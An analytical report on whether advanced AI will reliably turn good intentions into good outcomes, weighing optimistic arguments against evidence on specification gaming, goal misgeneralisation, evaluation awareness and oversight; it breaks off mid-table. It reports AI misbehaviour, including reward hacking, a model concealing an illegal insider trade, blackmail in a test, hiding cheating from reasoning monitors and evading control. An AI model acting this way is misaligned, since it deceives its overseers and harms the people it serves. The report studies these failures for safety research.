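# Will advanced AI amplify good human intentions? The optimistic arguments and the evidence on specification and optimisation failures

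## What the claim says and the concepts needed to test it

The amplification argument is that artificial intelligence (AI) will reliably turn good intentions into good outcomes because it responds to human intention. Earlier machines did what their controls made them do, regardless of what the operator meant. Current AI systems take instructions in ordinary language and can often work out what a person meant even when the wording is poor. Some writers infer that, as these systems grow more capable, people who want good things will get more of them.

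The argument depends on a series of steps. A person has a good intention and conveys it through a *specification*, which may be an instruction, a reward, a test or a scoring rubric. Training or prompting makes an AI system respond to the specification. The system then acts, and the outcome is good. If any step fails, the conclusion no longer follows, though the outcome might still be good by luck.

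*Intention* here means what a person is trying to bring about, including the limits they take for granted and do not state. For example, a clinic manager who asks an AI system to fill next month's appointments from the waiting list wants patients to see a doctor sooner. The manager also wants urgent cases to go first and medical details to stay private, but would think it odd to have to mention either.

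*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Google DeepMind, sorts the risks of advanced AI into four overlapping areas: misuse, misalignment, mistakes and structural risks. In misuse, the user wants to do harm. In misalignment, the system knowingly causes harm that its developer did not intend, and in a mistake it causes harm without knowing. Structural risks come from the interaction of many people, organisations and systems, where changing any one of them would not have prevented the harm.

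The amplification argument starts from a good intention, so it rules out misuse by assumption. This limits the argument, because a system that amplifies whatever its user intends will also amplify bad intentions. In *Misalignment or misuse?*, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) argue that future generally intelligent AI agents would create a substantial risk of catastrophic misuse precisely if they were aligned with human goals.

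### Three claims in one

"The system understands what I want", "the system will do what I want" and "things will go well" are separate claims, though they are easy to conflate. Evidence for one need not be evidence for the next.

In this report, a system understands an intention if it can tell, across a wide range of cases, what the person would and would not accept, whether or not it has a mind. Researchers can test this understanding largely by asking the system questions. If the clinic's system correctly answers that a suspected cancer takes priority over a routine check-up, it has passed a small part of the test.

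To act on the intention, the system must also apply the knowledge shown in its answers when it has the appointment book open. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) argues against inferring conduct from answers. A questionnaire gives the model a short, self-contained description of a hypothetical situation, whereas an agent works inside an environment through additional software. On this view, it is a strong and unsubstantiated assumption that an agent's conduct will match the model's answers. The paper concedes that its own evidence against the assumption is preliminary, so the question remains open, and optimists cannot treat a model's sensible answers as a record of its conduct.

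A system can do what its user intends and still produce a bad outcome. Suppose the clinic's system understands the manager perfectly and fills every slot, as the manager hoped. When flu season arrives, the clinic has no room for emergencies because the manager's plan was short-sighted. *Key Concepts in AI Safety* (Rudner and Toner, 2021) makes the general point that a close match between what designers want and what a system does is necessary for trustworthy AI but not sufficient. The designers may be malicious or indifferent, or the system may fail for some unrelated reason.

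Better language models plainly strengthen the claim about understanding. How far they strengthen the other two is most of what is in dispute.

### Wiener's warning

The worry about the chain is much older than today's AI systems. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, the mathematician Norbert Wiener (1960) considered checkers programs that learned from records of past games and could beat their programmers after 10 to 20 hours of play. He warned that when people incompletely communicate a purpose they share with a machine, the results will disappoint, and that a fast machine may finish before anyone has the information needed to stop it. For example, a bottle factory run for maximum productivity could bankrupt its owner with unsalable bottles before the owner learns that production should have stopped six months earlier. He wrote that anyone who uses such a machine had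 better be sure that its purpose is "the purpose which we really desire and not merely a colorful imitation of it".

Wiener illustrated this warning with folk tales, including the sorcerer's apprentice, in which magic carries out instructions literally. An optimist can reply that language models are not so literal, since nobody needs to explain to a current chatbot that a bottle factory exists to sell bottles. This is a strong reply to half of the warning, but it doesn't address the other half, the difference in speed between machines and people.

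*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) uses a scale of control from the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. At one end, a system follows orders literally. Further along, it applies common sense to them, then models what the person wants. At the far end, it acts on what it believes people would approve of, without waiting for a command. The amplification argument needs a system well along this scale, but a system becomes harder to predict as it gets more room to interpret. Systems at both ends are dangerous, the first because it interprets too little and the last because it interprets too freely.

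### Proxies and the boat that never finished

Rudner and Toner distinguish three kinds of specification. The ideal specification is what the designer wants, such as a robot that moves a mug across a room promptly without breaking anything. The design specification is what the designer manages to write down, perhaps a formula that penalises slowness and closeness to other objects. The revealed specification is what the robot then does. The formula is a *proxy*, a measurable stand-in for what people want. Test scores and user ratings are also proxies.

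The standard example of what can go wrong comes from a boat-racing game, CoastRunners, which Jack Clark and Dario Amodei described in OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016). Most people would say that the aim of the game is to finish the race quickly and ahead of the others. But the game awards points for hitting targets along the route, and the researchers assumed that the score would reflect the aim. The agent they trained found an isolated lagoon where it could circle and knock over the same three targets each time they reappeared. Although it caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, it scored on average 20% higher than human players.

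This is *specification gaming*, which means scoring well on a specification through behaviour its author did not intend. Researchers often call it reward hacking, especially when it arises in training. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) point out in *Specification gaming* that the learning algorithm worked correctly and the fault lay in the reward.

They add that the fault matters more as algorithms improve. A weak algorithm may never find the lagoon and may race more or less as intended, while a strong one exploits a slight flaw the weak one would miss. *Optimisation pressure* is how hard a system or training process searches for whatever scores highest on a proxy. *Goodhart's law* is the tendency of a measure to stop tracking what it was meant to measure once people use it as a target. Mathematicians have formalised it in several ways.

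The boat example clearly shows how optimising a careless proxy can go wrong, but it tells us little about systems that understand people, because the agent had only the score to go on and no concept of a race. Clark and Amodei suggested that a small amount of human feedback might have prevented the circling, and that training on many similar games might supply a "common sense" reward. They also warned that an agent could generalise this common sense wrongly. Language models have since received something like both remedies.

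### How developers make a language model into an agent

A language model is a very large set of adjustable numbers that together turn one piece of text into another. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 independent experts, describes the stages in which developers build one. In the first stage, *pretraining*, the model learns to predict large amounts of mostly human text. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. When a prediction is wrong, the training algorithm adjusts the numbers a little. To predict how a customer will respond to a botched delivery, a model has to learn a good deal about what people want and resent, and the optimistic case draws heavily on this. But pretraining rewards accurate prediction rather than helpfulness, so a model gains as much from predicting a ransom note as from predicting a letter of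 thanks.

*Post-training* then shapes the pretrained model's behaviour with examples, feedback and rewards. Developers may give the model good answers to imitate. They also use *reinforcement learning*, which makes behaviour more likely when it earns a higher reward. The reward can be based on the preferences of people who judge the model's answers or, for mathematics and programming, on an automatic check of whether the answer is correct. These rewards are also proxies, since developers use a judge's approval to stand in for real help and a passed test for software that works.

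Developers make an *agent* by surrounding the model with software, known as scaffolding, that lets it plan, keep a memory, browse the web and operate a computer. A user states a goal in ordinary words, and the agent works towards it over many steps with little supervision. The agent therefore receives intentions from at least two sources, the developer through training and the user through the prompt. These intentions can conflict, so anyone who argues from "human intention" has to specify whose intention they mean.

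Training can also go wrong when the reward is right. Suppose OpenAI had repaired the boat's reward so that it rewarded only finishing, but every training course had ended at the eastern edge of the map. An agent that had learned to go east would have earned the full reward in training, then steered competently in the wrong direction on a course that ended in the west. In *goal misgeneralisation*, as here, an agent learns a goal that fits the training situations but differs from the intended goal in new ones. Usage in the field is loose, and *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) treats this term, specification gaming, reward hacking and "goodharting" as names for a similar underlying failure. The distinction is worth keeping because the remedy for specification gaming is a better reward, whereas goal misgeneralisation calls for more varied training.

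A wrong goal would be less alarming if people could always correct it. *Instrumental convergence* is the thesis that some sub-goals, such as surviving and acquiring resources, are useful for a wide range of final goals. If the thesis is true, an agent with almost any goal would have a reason to resist correction. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) sets out why sceptics doubt that catastrophe follows.

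### What "reliably" demands

The amplification argument holds that good intentions will reliably lead to good outcomes, which is a stronger claim than the undisputed one that they sometimes do. Reliability over many tasks requires a very low failure rate on each. If an agent fails at 1% of its tasks, its chance of completing 100 independent tasks without a failure is 0.99^100, or about 37%, so the chance of at least one failure is about 63%. To bring that down to 1%, the failure rate per task would have to fall to about one in 10,000.

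The calculation assumes that failures are independent, but real failures cluster. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, cites an analysis of data from METR, which measures how long a task AI agents can complete. When an agent attempted the same task several times, the attempts all succeeded or all failed in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% if they had been independent. Whether clustering lowers the chance of seeing a failure depends on how varied the tasks are. In the extreme case, an agent always fails at one task in a hundred and never at the others. Someone who gives it one randomly chosen task 100 times then has only a 1% chance of seeing any failure, while someone who gives it 100 different randomly chosen tasks has a 63% chance, as before.

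Reliability is harder to achieve on longer tasks. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of a task, where a task's length is the time a person would need to do it. On that model, an agent that succeeds half the time at ten-hour tasks would succeed 99% of the time only at tasks of about nine minutes, and raising that to 99.9% would shorten the tasks by another factor of ten. Ord has since concluded that the failure rate probably falls as a task goes on. Zhao replies that the success curves cannot establish this, because a mixture of easy and hard tasks, each with a constant failure rate, can produce the same curve. The exact figures are therefore uncertain, but on any of these accounts an agent that succeeds half the time is far from reliable.

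The severity of an AI agent's failures matters as well as their frequency. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) calculate an agent's safety score by multiplying how often it breaks a constraint by the average severity of the breaches, then subtracting the result from one. They keep this score out of their overall average because an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes catastrophic harm in the remaining 1% would look excellent on average. Even the separate score can fail to distinguish frequent minor breaches from rarer grave ones. On their scale a minor breach counts 0.25 and a grave one 1, so an agent with minor breaches in 4% of tasks gets the same score as one with grave breaches in 1%.

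How reliable an agent must be depends on whether a person checks its work. Rabanser and colleagues observe that an agent that succeeds at 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably at the rest may be a useful assistant under such checks and still be unacceptable on its own. For comparison, they cite the American aviation regulator's target of one catastrophic error in a billion flight hours.

### What different kinds of evidence can show

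Conceptual analysis can show that a step in the argument does not follow, but not how often systems fail. A mathematical proof holds for every system that meets its assumptions, but a real system may not meet them. In a controlled experiment, researchers can isolate a cause by changing only the reward, though they often design the setting to bring out the behaviour. A failure in ordinary use proves that failures happen outside the laboratory, but there is seldom a record of how many times the same system worked properly. Repeating a test on successive models can reveal a trend, as long as the test still measures the same thing.

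Experiments need the closest reading because so much of the argument depends on them. Uuk and colleagues graded 19 studies relevant to the loss of human control over AI. They asked whether each test measured the property it was meant to measure, whether it covered all of that property, and whether the result would carry over to real use. No study did well on the last question. For six of the eight properties they examined, including reward hacking and goal misgeneralisation, they judged the evidence "weakly plausible", which is a grade for the evidence, not an estimate of probability. They also argue that such weak tests do not refute the theoretical arguments, since the predicted behaviour may appear only in more capable systems. That is fair, but tests this weak also give the theory only weak support.

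A further difficulty is *evaluation awareness*, a model's recognition that it may be undergoing a test, which can change how it behaves. Uuk and colleagues looked at systems available up to mid-2025 and found that the evidence tilted slightly against models having the broader ability to recognise their own situation. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that models now regularly identify test prompts as tests. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that a simple classifier reading the internal activity of six models could distinguish test prompts from ordinary ones well above chance.

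The resulting error can go either way. A model may behave well because it detects a test, or, as *EvalDetectBench* (2026) notes, behave badly because it detects that actions in a simulation have no consequences. Test detection distorts evidence about conduct more than evidence about understanding, because a model can fake good behaviour more easily than knowledge. It can hide what it knows, but it cannot display knowledge it lacks.

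## The arguments for expecting good intentions to carry through

Writers who expect AI to turn good intentions into good outcomes give several reasons, which support different steps between intention and outcome. Some concern technology in general, some concern what a model learns from human writing, and others concern what developers can do when a model goes wrong. An objection to one may not apply to the others, so they need to be considered separately.

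### Technology as an amplifier

In 2004 the computer scientist Kentaro Toyama moved to Bangalore to help lead Microsoft's new research centre there. Bergstein (2015) recounts in *Putting Technology in Its Place* that Toyama and his colleagues launched dozens of projects that used computers and internet connections to improve education and reduce poverty, but often could not repeat the success of their early pilots. The University of Michigan's *How well does technology solve social problems?* describes software that worked in one Indian school but failed in the schools around it. By Toyama's account, only the first school had a supportive principal and an engaged teacher.

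In *Technology as Amplifier in International Development* (2011), Toyama argues that technology multiplies what people can already do, in the direction they already intend. He contrasts this with the common assumption that technology adds a fixed benefit wherever it arrives. Suppose a tool multiplies a school's results by five. A strong school goes from 4 to 20 and a weak one from 1 to 5, so the gap between them grows from 3 to 15. A school that achieves nothing stays at zero, and an institution that does harm goes from −2 to −10. By 2016 Toyama was calling this a "Law of Amplification" in the abstract of a conference talk, the AAAS's *Technological Amplification in International Development*.

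The law yields an argument for optimism about AI:

1. Technology multiplies what people can do, in the direction they intend.
2. AI is an exceptionally powerful technology.
3. Many people have good intentions and the competence to act on them.
4. Therefore AI will greatly increase the good that these people do.

Testing the first premise requires measuring human support separately from a project's result, because it is easy to say after a failure that the support was missing. Toyama's own projects would not be enough for this, but two bodies of research he cites come closer. Mark Warschauer found that computers could improve education in well-run schools with strong teachers, but had no effect or did harm in schools struggling with the basics. Phillip Tichenor and colleagues found in 1970 that people of higher socio-economic status absorbed most of the information in the mass media, which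 suggests that public-information campaigns can widen the knowledge gap they are meant to close.

One objection is that the first premise applies just as well to bad intentions. Toyama makes this point himself, using corrupt officials as his example, and his website describes technology as having little or negative impact where human forces are "indifferent, dysfunctional, or corrupt". So the law supports a conclusion about competent, well-meaning people, but the overall outcome depends on how much of each kind of intention there is to amplify. Toyama also infers from the law that technology does the least good where institutions are weakest, which is where development is most needed.

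It also matters whose intentions the technology amplifies. Toyama describes aid workers who gave computers to the poor and were surprised that people did not rush to learn about health or improve their job skills. In villages with a computer, the main users were young men playing games, watching films or looking at adult content. Toyama does not blame them, since well-paid office workers also use their phones mostly for fun. But the computers amplified the users' intentions, and the aid workers' intentions counted for little. Feedback Labs' *Is technology a bridge or a jack* also repeats Toyama's observation that when children in rural India received computers, upper-caste boys always held the mouse. Feedback Labs replies that people who understand such social systems can adapt the technology to include more of those it leaves out. That is fair, but it makes the good outcome depend on the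 designer's understanding as well as on good intentions.

Toyama's theory faces a deeper difficulty with AI agents, because it assumes that people supply the intent and technology is "merely a tool". Unlike a laptop, an AI agent may have an objective that competes with its owner's, because training shapes what it pursues before anyone uses it. The agent in CoastRunners, for example, pursued the score rather than amplifying its designers' wish for the boat to win races.

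Optimists may want to drop the tool assumption anyway. Toyama imagines a researcher and a poor farmer who each have an internet connection and 24 hours to raise money for charity. The researcher would raise far more, thanks to education, contacts and confidence. A capable AI agent could write the farmer's appeal, find donors and answer their questions, and so supply some of the capacity that Toyama thought technology could never replace. But an agent that does this much of the work also makes many of the decisions, so whether it carries out the farmer's good intention depends on what it is disposed to do. AI therefore becomes less like the tools from which Toyama derived his law as it makes up for more of the capacity that people lack.

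### What models absorb from human writing

If an AI system has dispositions of its own, the optimist needs a reason to expect good ones. The Cosmos Institute's *Alignment By Default?*, an essay of April 2026, finds one in pretraining. To predict text, a model has to learn more than vocabulary. A promise binds the speaker, an accusation calls for a response, and an excuse admits a standard while pleading an exception to it. A model that can predict how such exchanges continue has picked up these relations, along with a good deal about what people count as helpful, fair or harmful. The essay's other main premise is that post-training selects among dispositions that pretraining has already produced, and does not install values from scratch. It concludes that people should expect partial alignment by default from systems built in this way, and more of it as larger models learn human norms in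 finer detail. (A system is aligned, roughly, if its goals and conduct match what people want.)

The essay criticises the orthogonality thesis, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's claim that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal. The Cosmos Institute accepts this as an abstract possibility but denies that it helps predict what language models will be like. This seems right as far as it goes, because we can't work out what a system that learned from billions of human sentences is likely to want just from knowing that a very intelligent system could want anything.

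As evidence, the essay cites a March 2026 study that compared how well pretrained models and their post-trained versions predicted thousands of human decisions in strategic games. In games of several rounds, where people reciprocate and retaliate, the pretrained models predicted decisions better by a ratio of nearly ten to one. In one-shot games, where people stay closer to game-theoretic strategy, the post-trained models did better. This fits the idea that pretraining teaches a broad range of human behaviour and post-training narrows it. However, that range includes retaliation, and a system can predict what people do without sharing their scruples.

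The essay also addresses the worry that its thesis is unfalsifiable, since a defender could credit pretraining with every good result and dismiss every bad one as an oddity. It names two observations that would count against the thesis. One is that changing how a prompt is framed does not affect how far a pretrained model tends towards human behaviour. The other is that post-training can align an agent that has never had human language, demonstrations or reward signals as readily as it aligns a language model.

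Neither test is very demanding. A pretrained model will continue a polite letter politely and a rude one rudely, so the first observation will not occur, but this shows only that the model has learned the norms of both kinds of letter. The second test would be more informative, if anyone could run it. Yet if the language model did better, as it probably would, the result would show that human text helps with alignment without showing that it helps enough to rely on. The essay later makes a more useful prediction, that some gains in alignment should arrive "for free" with richer pretraining. This is hard to test because developers tend to change several things at once. The essay asks whether Claude 3.5 Sonnet was better aligned than Claude 3 Sonnet because of pretraining, better data selection or better safeguards around the model, but it does not have the evidence to answer.

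The most serious objection starts from the essay's admission that models "inherit all of us", not just the best of humanity. Human writing is full of people who bluff, cut corners and cover their tracks. The essay describes an experiment in which Anthropic, Claude's developer, found patterns of activity inside Claude Sonnet 4.5 that correspond to emotions, and traced them back to pretraining. When the researchers strengthened the "desperate" pattern, the model resorted to blackmail more often in a test. The Cosmos Institute likens a model that cheats under pressure to an overworked and poorly supervised employee, and sees the remedies as familiar, such as better instructions, better review and incentives to report partial failure honestly.

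That is more hopeful than a machine with an alien goal. But employers supplement the average decency of their employees with references, contracts, audits and the threat of dismissal. If a model's dispositions come from the whole range of human conduct, it will need comparable arrangements, and a good outcome will depend on them as much as on what the model absorbed.

### Goals in plain language

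Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2023), in *Language Agents Reduce the Risk of Existential Catastrophe*, base their optimism on how developers build language agents. A language agent, in their sense, stores its goals, beliefs and plans as ordinary sentences in a file. Software passes the relevant sentences to a language model, the model writes a plan, and the agent acts on it. In one demonstration, researchers filled a simulated town, Smallville, with such agents. One agent started the day with the goal of running in a local election and spent the day persuading its neighbours to vote for it.

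The argument has three premises:

1. People can give a language agent its goal in words, without having to turn the goal into a formula.
2. The language model has enough common sense to interpret those words as people mean them, even in unfamiliar situations.
3. People, or simpler AI systems, can read the agent's plans and stop a dangerous one.

From these they conclude that language agents make a catastrophe through loss of control much less likely.

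They illustrate the problem with a Lego experiment. Researchers wanted an agent to stack a red brick on a blue one, and rewarded it for the height of the red brick's underside. The agent learned to flip the red brick over instead. The researchers could have told a language agent to "put the red Legos on top of the blue Legos", and a model such as GPT-4 can distinguish stacking a brick from flipping it. In another experiment, an agent learned to seek out a yellow diagonal line, which left it unclear whether the colour or the shape mattered. When offered a choice between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line, it tended to choose the gem. With a language agent, a person can specify whether colour or shape matters.

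Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini illustrate how this might affect the risk using estimates by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, all of which assume that someone has built artificial general intelligence. Carlsmith gives a probability of 0.4 that systems that do not seek power will be much harder to build than systems that do, 0.65 that some systems will then meet conditions that lead them to seek power, 0.4 that this will permanently disempower humanity, and 0.95 that such disempowerment would be an existential catastrophe. The product of these probabilities is about 10%. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini suggest that language agents might reduce the first and third figures by a factor of ten and the second by half, which would make the product 0.04 × 0.325 × 0.04 × 0.95, or about 0.05%. With smaller reductions of a half, a quarter and a half, it would be about 1.9%.

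They offer these numbers as illustrations and did not base the sizes of the reductions on measurements. All three reductions depend on the language model faithfully turning the stated goal into a plan, so if it doesn't, they all fail together. Someone who thinks there is an even chance that the model is faithful, and who would go back to a 10% risk if it is not, should put the risk at about 5%, a hundred times the more optimistic figure.

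Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini give reasons to trust the model. It isn't told that its answers control an agent, so it has no incentive to mislead and no information about how each answer would affect what the agent does. Its weights also stay fixed while the agent runs, so it could pursue a long-term scheme only by storing the scheme in the agent's memory, where people could read it. This was a reasonable description of the agents they had in mind in 2023, but it does not fit current ones. Developers now use reinforcement learning to make models better at working as agents, and they tell the model which tools it has and what the tools do. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini recognised that developers might be pushed towards reinforcement learning if language agents performed worse than agents trained that way, and they suggested using it only for narrow skills. When it shapes the agent more broadly,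 the agent's behaviour depends on the reward as well as the goal in the file, so the problem of proxies returns.

The third premise has its own difficulty, because reading a plan helps only if the plan reflects what is driving the agent. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini discuss a 2023 study by Turpin and colleagues, who planted hints in their questions and found that GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 sometimes followed a hint but gave a justification that did not mention it. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini tried similar questions on GPT-4 and did not find the effect. Their result is mildly reassuring about one kind of hint, but it does not establish that written plans are faithful in general.

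### Understanding a wish and being moved by it

An example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, quoted in the philosopher David Thorstad's *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, shows how much common sense can contribute. People ask a superintelligent system to cure cancer as quickly as possible, because someone dies of it every 3.5 seconds. Within weeks the system has induced tumours in every living person, since this is the fastest way to run the trials. Thorstad gave GPT-4o the same goal and got a list of sensible strategies, then asked whether it would consider infecting everyone with tumours to speed up the research. It refused, saying the point was to save lives and end suffering.

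The exchange is good evidence that Russell's story does not describe how language models interpret instructions. Thorstad uses it only to argue that we can't assume a superintelligent system would interpret a goal so crudely. It is much weaker evidence of what an agent would do, because Thorstad's question named the plan to give every human being a tumour, and the model only had to recognise that the plan was monstrous. An agent working on a hard problem has to notice the harm in plans that nobody has pointed out, and that harm will usually be less obvious.

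Another objection is that even a model that noticed every such harm might not try to prevent it, because a system can understand a wish perfectly without being guided by it. Confidence tricksters, for instance, need to know what their victims hope for. For good intentions to carry through, the wish has to guide what the system does, even when something else would earn a higher reward.

Soares (2023), in *Quick takes on "AI is easy to control"*, complains that people constantly confuse understanding what humans want with caring about it. In his view, nobody ever disputed that an advanced AI could work out what humans want, and the hard part is getting it to care. He draws an analogy with evolution. Natural selection favoured ancestors who left many descendants, and people now understand this quite well. They still invented contraception, because evolution gave them desires for other things,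 which used to go along with having children and no longer have to. On this analogy, a model might care about things that matched its developers' wishes during training but no longer matched them later, even though it understood those wishes throughout.

The Cosmos Institute doubts that a language model can be competent with words yet indifferent to the norms for using them. It argues that meaning depends on use, so a model cannot learn what words mean while setting those norms aside. If a system's whole competence consists in activating such norms, indifference to them "may not be possible". Similarly, someone who moves chess pieces with no regard for the rules is not playing chess, so we would not call them a skilful player with unusual aims.

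The chess comparison also shows the limit of this reply, since a person who cheats at chess knows the rules as well as anyone. The essay itself includes the objection that being able to play both a saint and a villain doesn't make an actor a saint. Playing the villain takes just as firm a grasp of the norms, because a convincing liar has to know what an honest person would say. So a model might be unable to separate meaning from norms and still use its knowledge of both to break a norm.

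According to the essay, this broad grasp of human conduct is what makes post-training work. That may well be true, but then the outcome depends on post-training, which rewards proxies. Suppose a programmer asks for working software and the reward depends on passing a set of tests. For a model that understands the request perfectly, the quickest way to pass may still be to write code that recognises the tests. If training rewards such code often enough, the model will learn to write it, even though it may be able to explain why the programmer would object.

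### Whether AI is easier to shape than people are

Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope take on the question of motivation more directly in their essay *AI is easy to control* (2023). Byrnes (2023) quotes from it at length in *Thoughts on "AI is easy to control" by Pope & Belrose*. Their central argument is a comparison with bringing up children:

1. Parents cannot see or edit a child's brain, so they have to rely on crude tools such as role models, rewards and punishments.
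2. Even so, most people take on the values of their culture fairly well.
3. Developers can adjust an AI system's internal workings directly, control everything it takes in, and repeat an experiment as often as they like after resetting its memory.
4. Therefore developers should be able to shape AI systems more reliably than parents shape children.

Belrose and Pope put the risk of human extinction from AI at about 1%. They argue that if a model had a secret plan to kill people, training would tend to dismantle it, because the plan would take up circuitry that could be used to improve the model's performance.

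Byrnes thinks the second premise overstates what parents contribute. Children are born with drives to fit in, imitate and care about others, and on this view parents deserve almost as little credit for a child's kindness as for the child's four-chambered heart. Nobody knows how to write those drives down, and training on human feedback does not copy them, because it approximates the preferences of adults instead. If Byrnes is right, the success of child-rearing shows that crude tools work on creatures that evolution has already made sociable. An optimist could reply that pretraining on human text gives a model a comparable head start, but this is the Cosmos Institute's argument, so the comparison with children would then depend on that argument.

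The third premise is true in an important sense, but critics dispute what follows from it. Byrnes points out that developers can view all the billions of numbers in a language model and still need decades to explain why it wrote "apple" and not "banana". People could eventually learn how to align models by studying how they work, but Soares expects them to learn how to make models more capable first.

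Pope replied that Soares had misread the argument, which does not depend on anyone understanding the numbers. He said that adjusting them directly works better than rewards and punishments from outside, even when nobody knows how the system functions. Pope is right that training works this way, but somebody still has to choose a target for the adjustments. OpenAI's researchers could adjust their boat-racing agent's numbers directly, and the adjustments helped it score more points by circling the lagoon. If the third premise is true, developers have great power to produce whatever they measure, which makes the choice of measure more important.

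The argument about secret plans has a similar gap. Training removes a plan only if the plan lowers measured performance, and a plan that lay idle during training might lower it very little. Byrnes observes that people can hold a desire for years, while thinking millions of other thoughts, without their brains overwriting it. Disuse alone therefore doesn't always remove a desire. But Byrnes suspects that brains revise desires by a cruder method than the one developers use on language models, so the comparison doesn't prove that models could also keep a desire they weren't using.

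The best part of the case is probably that developers can repeat experiments, resetting an AI system's memory and running the same scenario a thousand times, which no psychologist can do with a person. Soares doubted, however, that developers could make an advanced system believe it had real opportunities when it was in a simulation, and models have since become good at recognising tests. Byrnes objects that a brain changes permanently as it thinks, whereas the numbers in a language model stay fixed while it works on a problem. If future AI systems learn continually, as brains do, a test result may no longer apply once the system has learned something new. Developers could let the system learn during their experiments too, but they would have to anticipate what it might meet over years of use. Byrnes grants that many of the essay's claims seem plausible for systems trained like today's language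 models, but does not expect the most powerful future systems to be trained that way.

In reply to Soares, Pope also made the bolder claim that human values are easy for a model to learn and to connect to its decisions, so models will become aligned as they grow more capable, before any of them can destroy civilisation. The distinction between understanding and caring does not refute this claim, which is about what motivates a model. Soares expects that dangerous capabilities will come first. He thinks feedback ties a model's motives to human wishes only within the narrow conditions of training, and that the tie will break when those conditions and the model's abilities change. Experiments on what training teaches models to pursue can help settle this factual disagreement.

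Byrnes's main reason for pessimism would remain even if Belrose and Pope were right about all of this, since an easy solution helps only if people use it. Byrnes expects some people to build an AI that pursues one result above everything else because they badly want that result, such as winning a war, getting rich or making better solar cells. The amplification argument can set aside the warmonger, but not a well-meaning engineer who wants cheap solar power so much that obedience and restraint look like obstacles.

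### Failing, learning and correcting

Developers may not need to get everything right, as long as they can notice their mistakes and fix them. Garriga-Alonso (2025) takes this view in *Alignment will happen by default. What's next?* and says that recent evidence has made it increasingly convincing, though not certain. The argument is roughly that when models misbehave, it usually shows, often in reasoning that people can read, and developers then reduce the misbehaviour from one release to the next. A well-aligned model can also help supervise the training of its successor, so each generation starts from a good position. If this continues, developers' existing tools will probably be enough.

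One piece of evidence is a test by Apollo Research, an organisation that studies deception in AI systems. A model acting as a stock trader learns of a coming merger from an insider, while a manager stresses that everyone is counting on the model. The model makes the illegal trade and conceals the reason. Garriga-Alonso reads this as obedience, because the manager seemed to want both the trade and deniability. In support, Garriga-Alonso cites Apollo's finding that the behaviour occurred close to 0% of the time when instructions strongly discouraged it and close to 100% when they strongly encouraged it.

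The result shows that explicit instructions can have a powerful effect, but it supports the amplification argument less than it seems to. If the model read the manager correctly, it amplified a bad intention, much as Toyama's law would predict. If it misread the manager, it broke the law because nobody had told it not to. An honest manager assumes that the trader will obey the law, and the amplification argument needs a model that respects such limits without having them spelled out.

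Garriga-Alonso also describes attempts to correct bad behaviour. Cundy and Gleave (2025) trained a lie detector on a model's internal activity, used it to set rewards, and cut the rate of lying from 25% to 5%. The result impressed Garriga-Alonso partly because the model did not learn to fool the detector, even though the researchers never updated it. The research organisation FAR AI studied jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's safeguards. It found that larger models were not consistently harder to jailbreak unless developers had trained them for safety, but that they learned more efficiently from such training. Garriga-Alonso calls this "basically a wash". The finding is evidence against the idea that alignment improves automatically with capability, but it is consistent with developers being able to improve alignment deliberately.

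Garriga-Alonso reports seeing less reward hacking than expected and says that each release seems to reduce it. Models also tend to admit, when asked, that such cheating is wrong. These admissions are further evidence of understanding, but when a model cheats and then disavows the cheating, its understanding did not stop it. Repeated measurements of successive models are better evidence of whether cheating is declining than anyone's impressions.

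Even if the trend is as good as Garriga-Alonso believes, the argument assumes that developers will detect the failures that matter. Garriga-Alonso thinks they will, because current models are not clever enough to hide a scheme and will reveal it in their written reasoning "unless you train them not to". But if developers punish a model whenever its reasoning mentions cheating, it may learn either to stop cheating or only to stop mentioning it, and anyone who reads only the reasoning could not tell which. Using one model to supervise the next raises a related problem, because a supervisor is unlikely to report a fault that it shares. For example, a model that has learned to value confident answers over accurate ones will tend to give high marks to a successor with the same habit, and developers who rely on those marks will see nothing to correct. Some independent check is therefore necessary,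 and people can provide it only while they can judge the work.

The argument also assumes that people can correct a failure after it happens. So far they nearly always could. If the clinic's system double-books an afternoon, the manager apologises to the patients and changes the instructions, and a developer can withdraw a model that cheats at programming. Soares worries about the first system with a real chance of escaping human control. Until then, people will have tested their theories of how AI behaves only on systems without that chance, and first theories often fail in new conditions. Newtonian mechanics passed every test for a long time before physicists found that it was wrong at very high energies and revised it. Soares doubts that people would get a second attempt with an AI that had taken control.

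Garriga-Alonso responds by asking why models would suddenly start scheming to take over the world if they have never shown signs of it. The argument is somewhat persuasive for small steps from one model to the next, since a new tendency might well appear in a mild form while it is still harmless. But current models would gain nothing by planning a takeover they could not carry out, whatever their values, so the absence of such plans from their reasoning is weak evidence about a model that could carry one out.

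## Why human intention is hard to define and to infer

The optimistic arguments mostly concern whether an AI system will understand an intention and act on it. They assume that the person has a definite intention and that the person's words and actions are enough to identify it. Both assumptions are true for many everyday requests, but when they are false, even a capable and willing system can have no definite intention to follow.

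### One request, six answers

In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, Gabriel (2020) distinguishes six things an AI system could follow: a person's instructions, the intentions they express, the preferences their behaviour reveals, the preferences they would have if they were rational and informed, their interests, and moral values.

Suppose Nadia, who lives in Berlin, types "book me the cheapest flight to Vienna on Friday". Her cousin is getting married there at noon on Saturday. What the system should do depends on which of the six it follows.

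| What the system follows | What it does for Nadia |
|---|---|
| Instructions | Books the cheapest Friday ticket, which has two stops and lands on Saturday evening |
| Expressed intentions | Books the cheapest ticket that gets her to the wedding on time |
| Revealed preferences | Books a direct flight with extra legroom, because she always asks for the cheapest flight and then pays for comfort |
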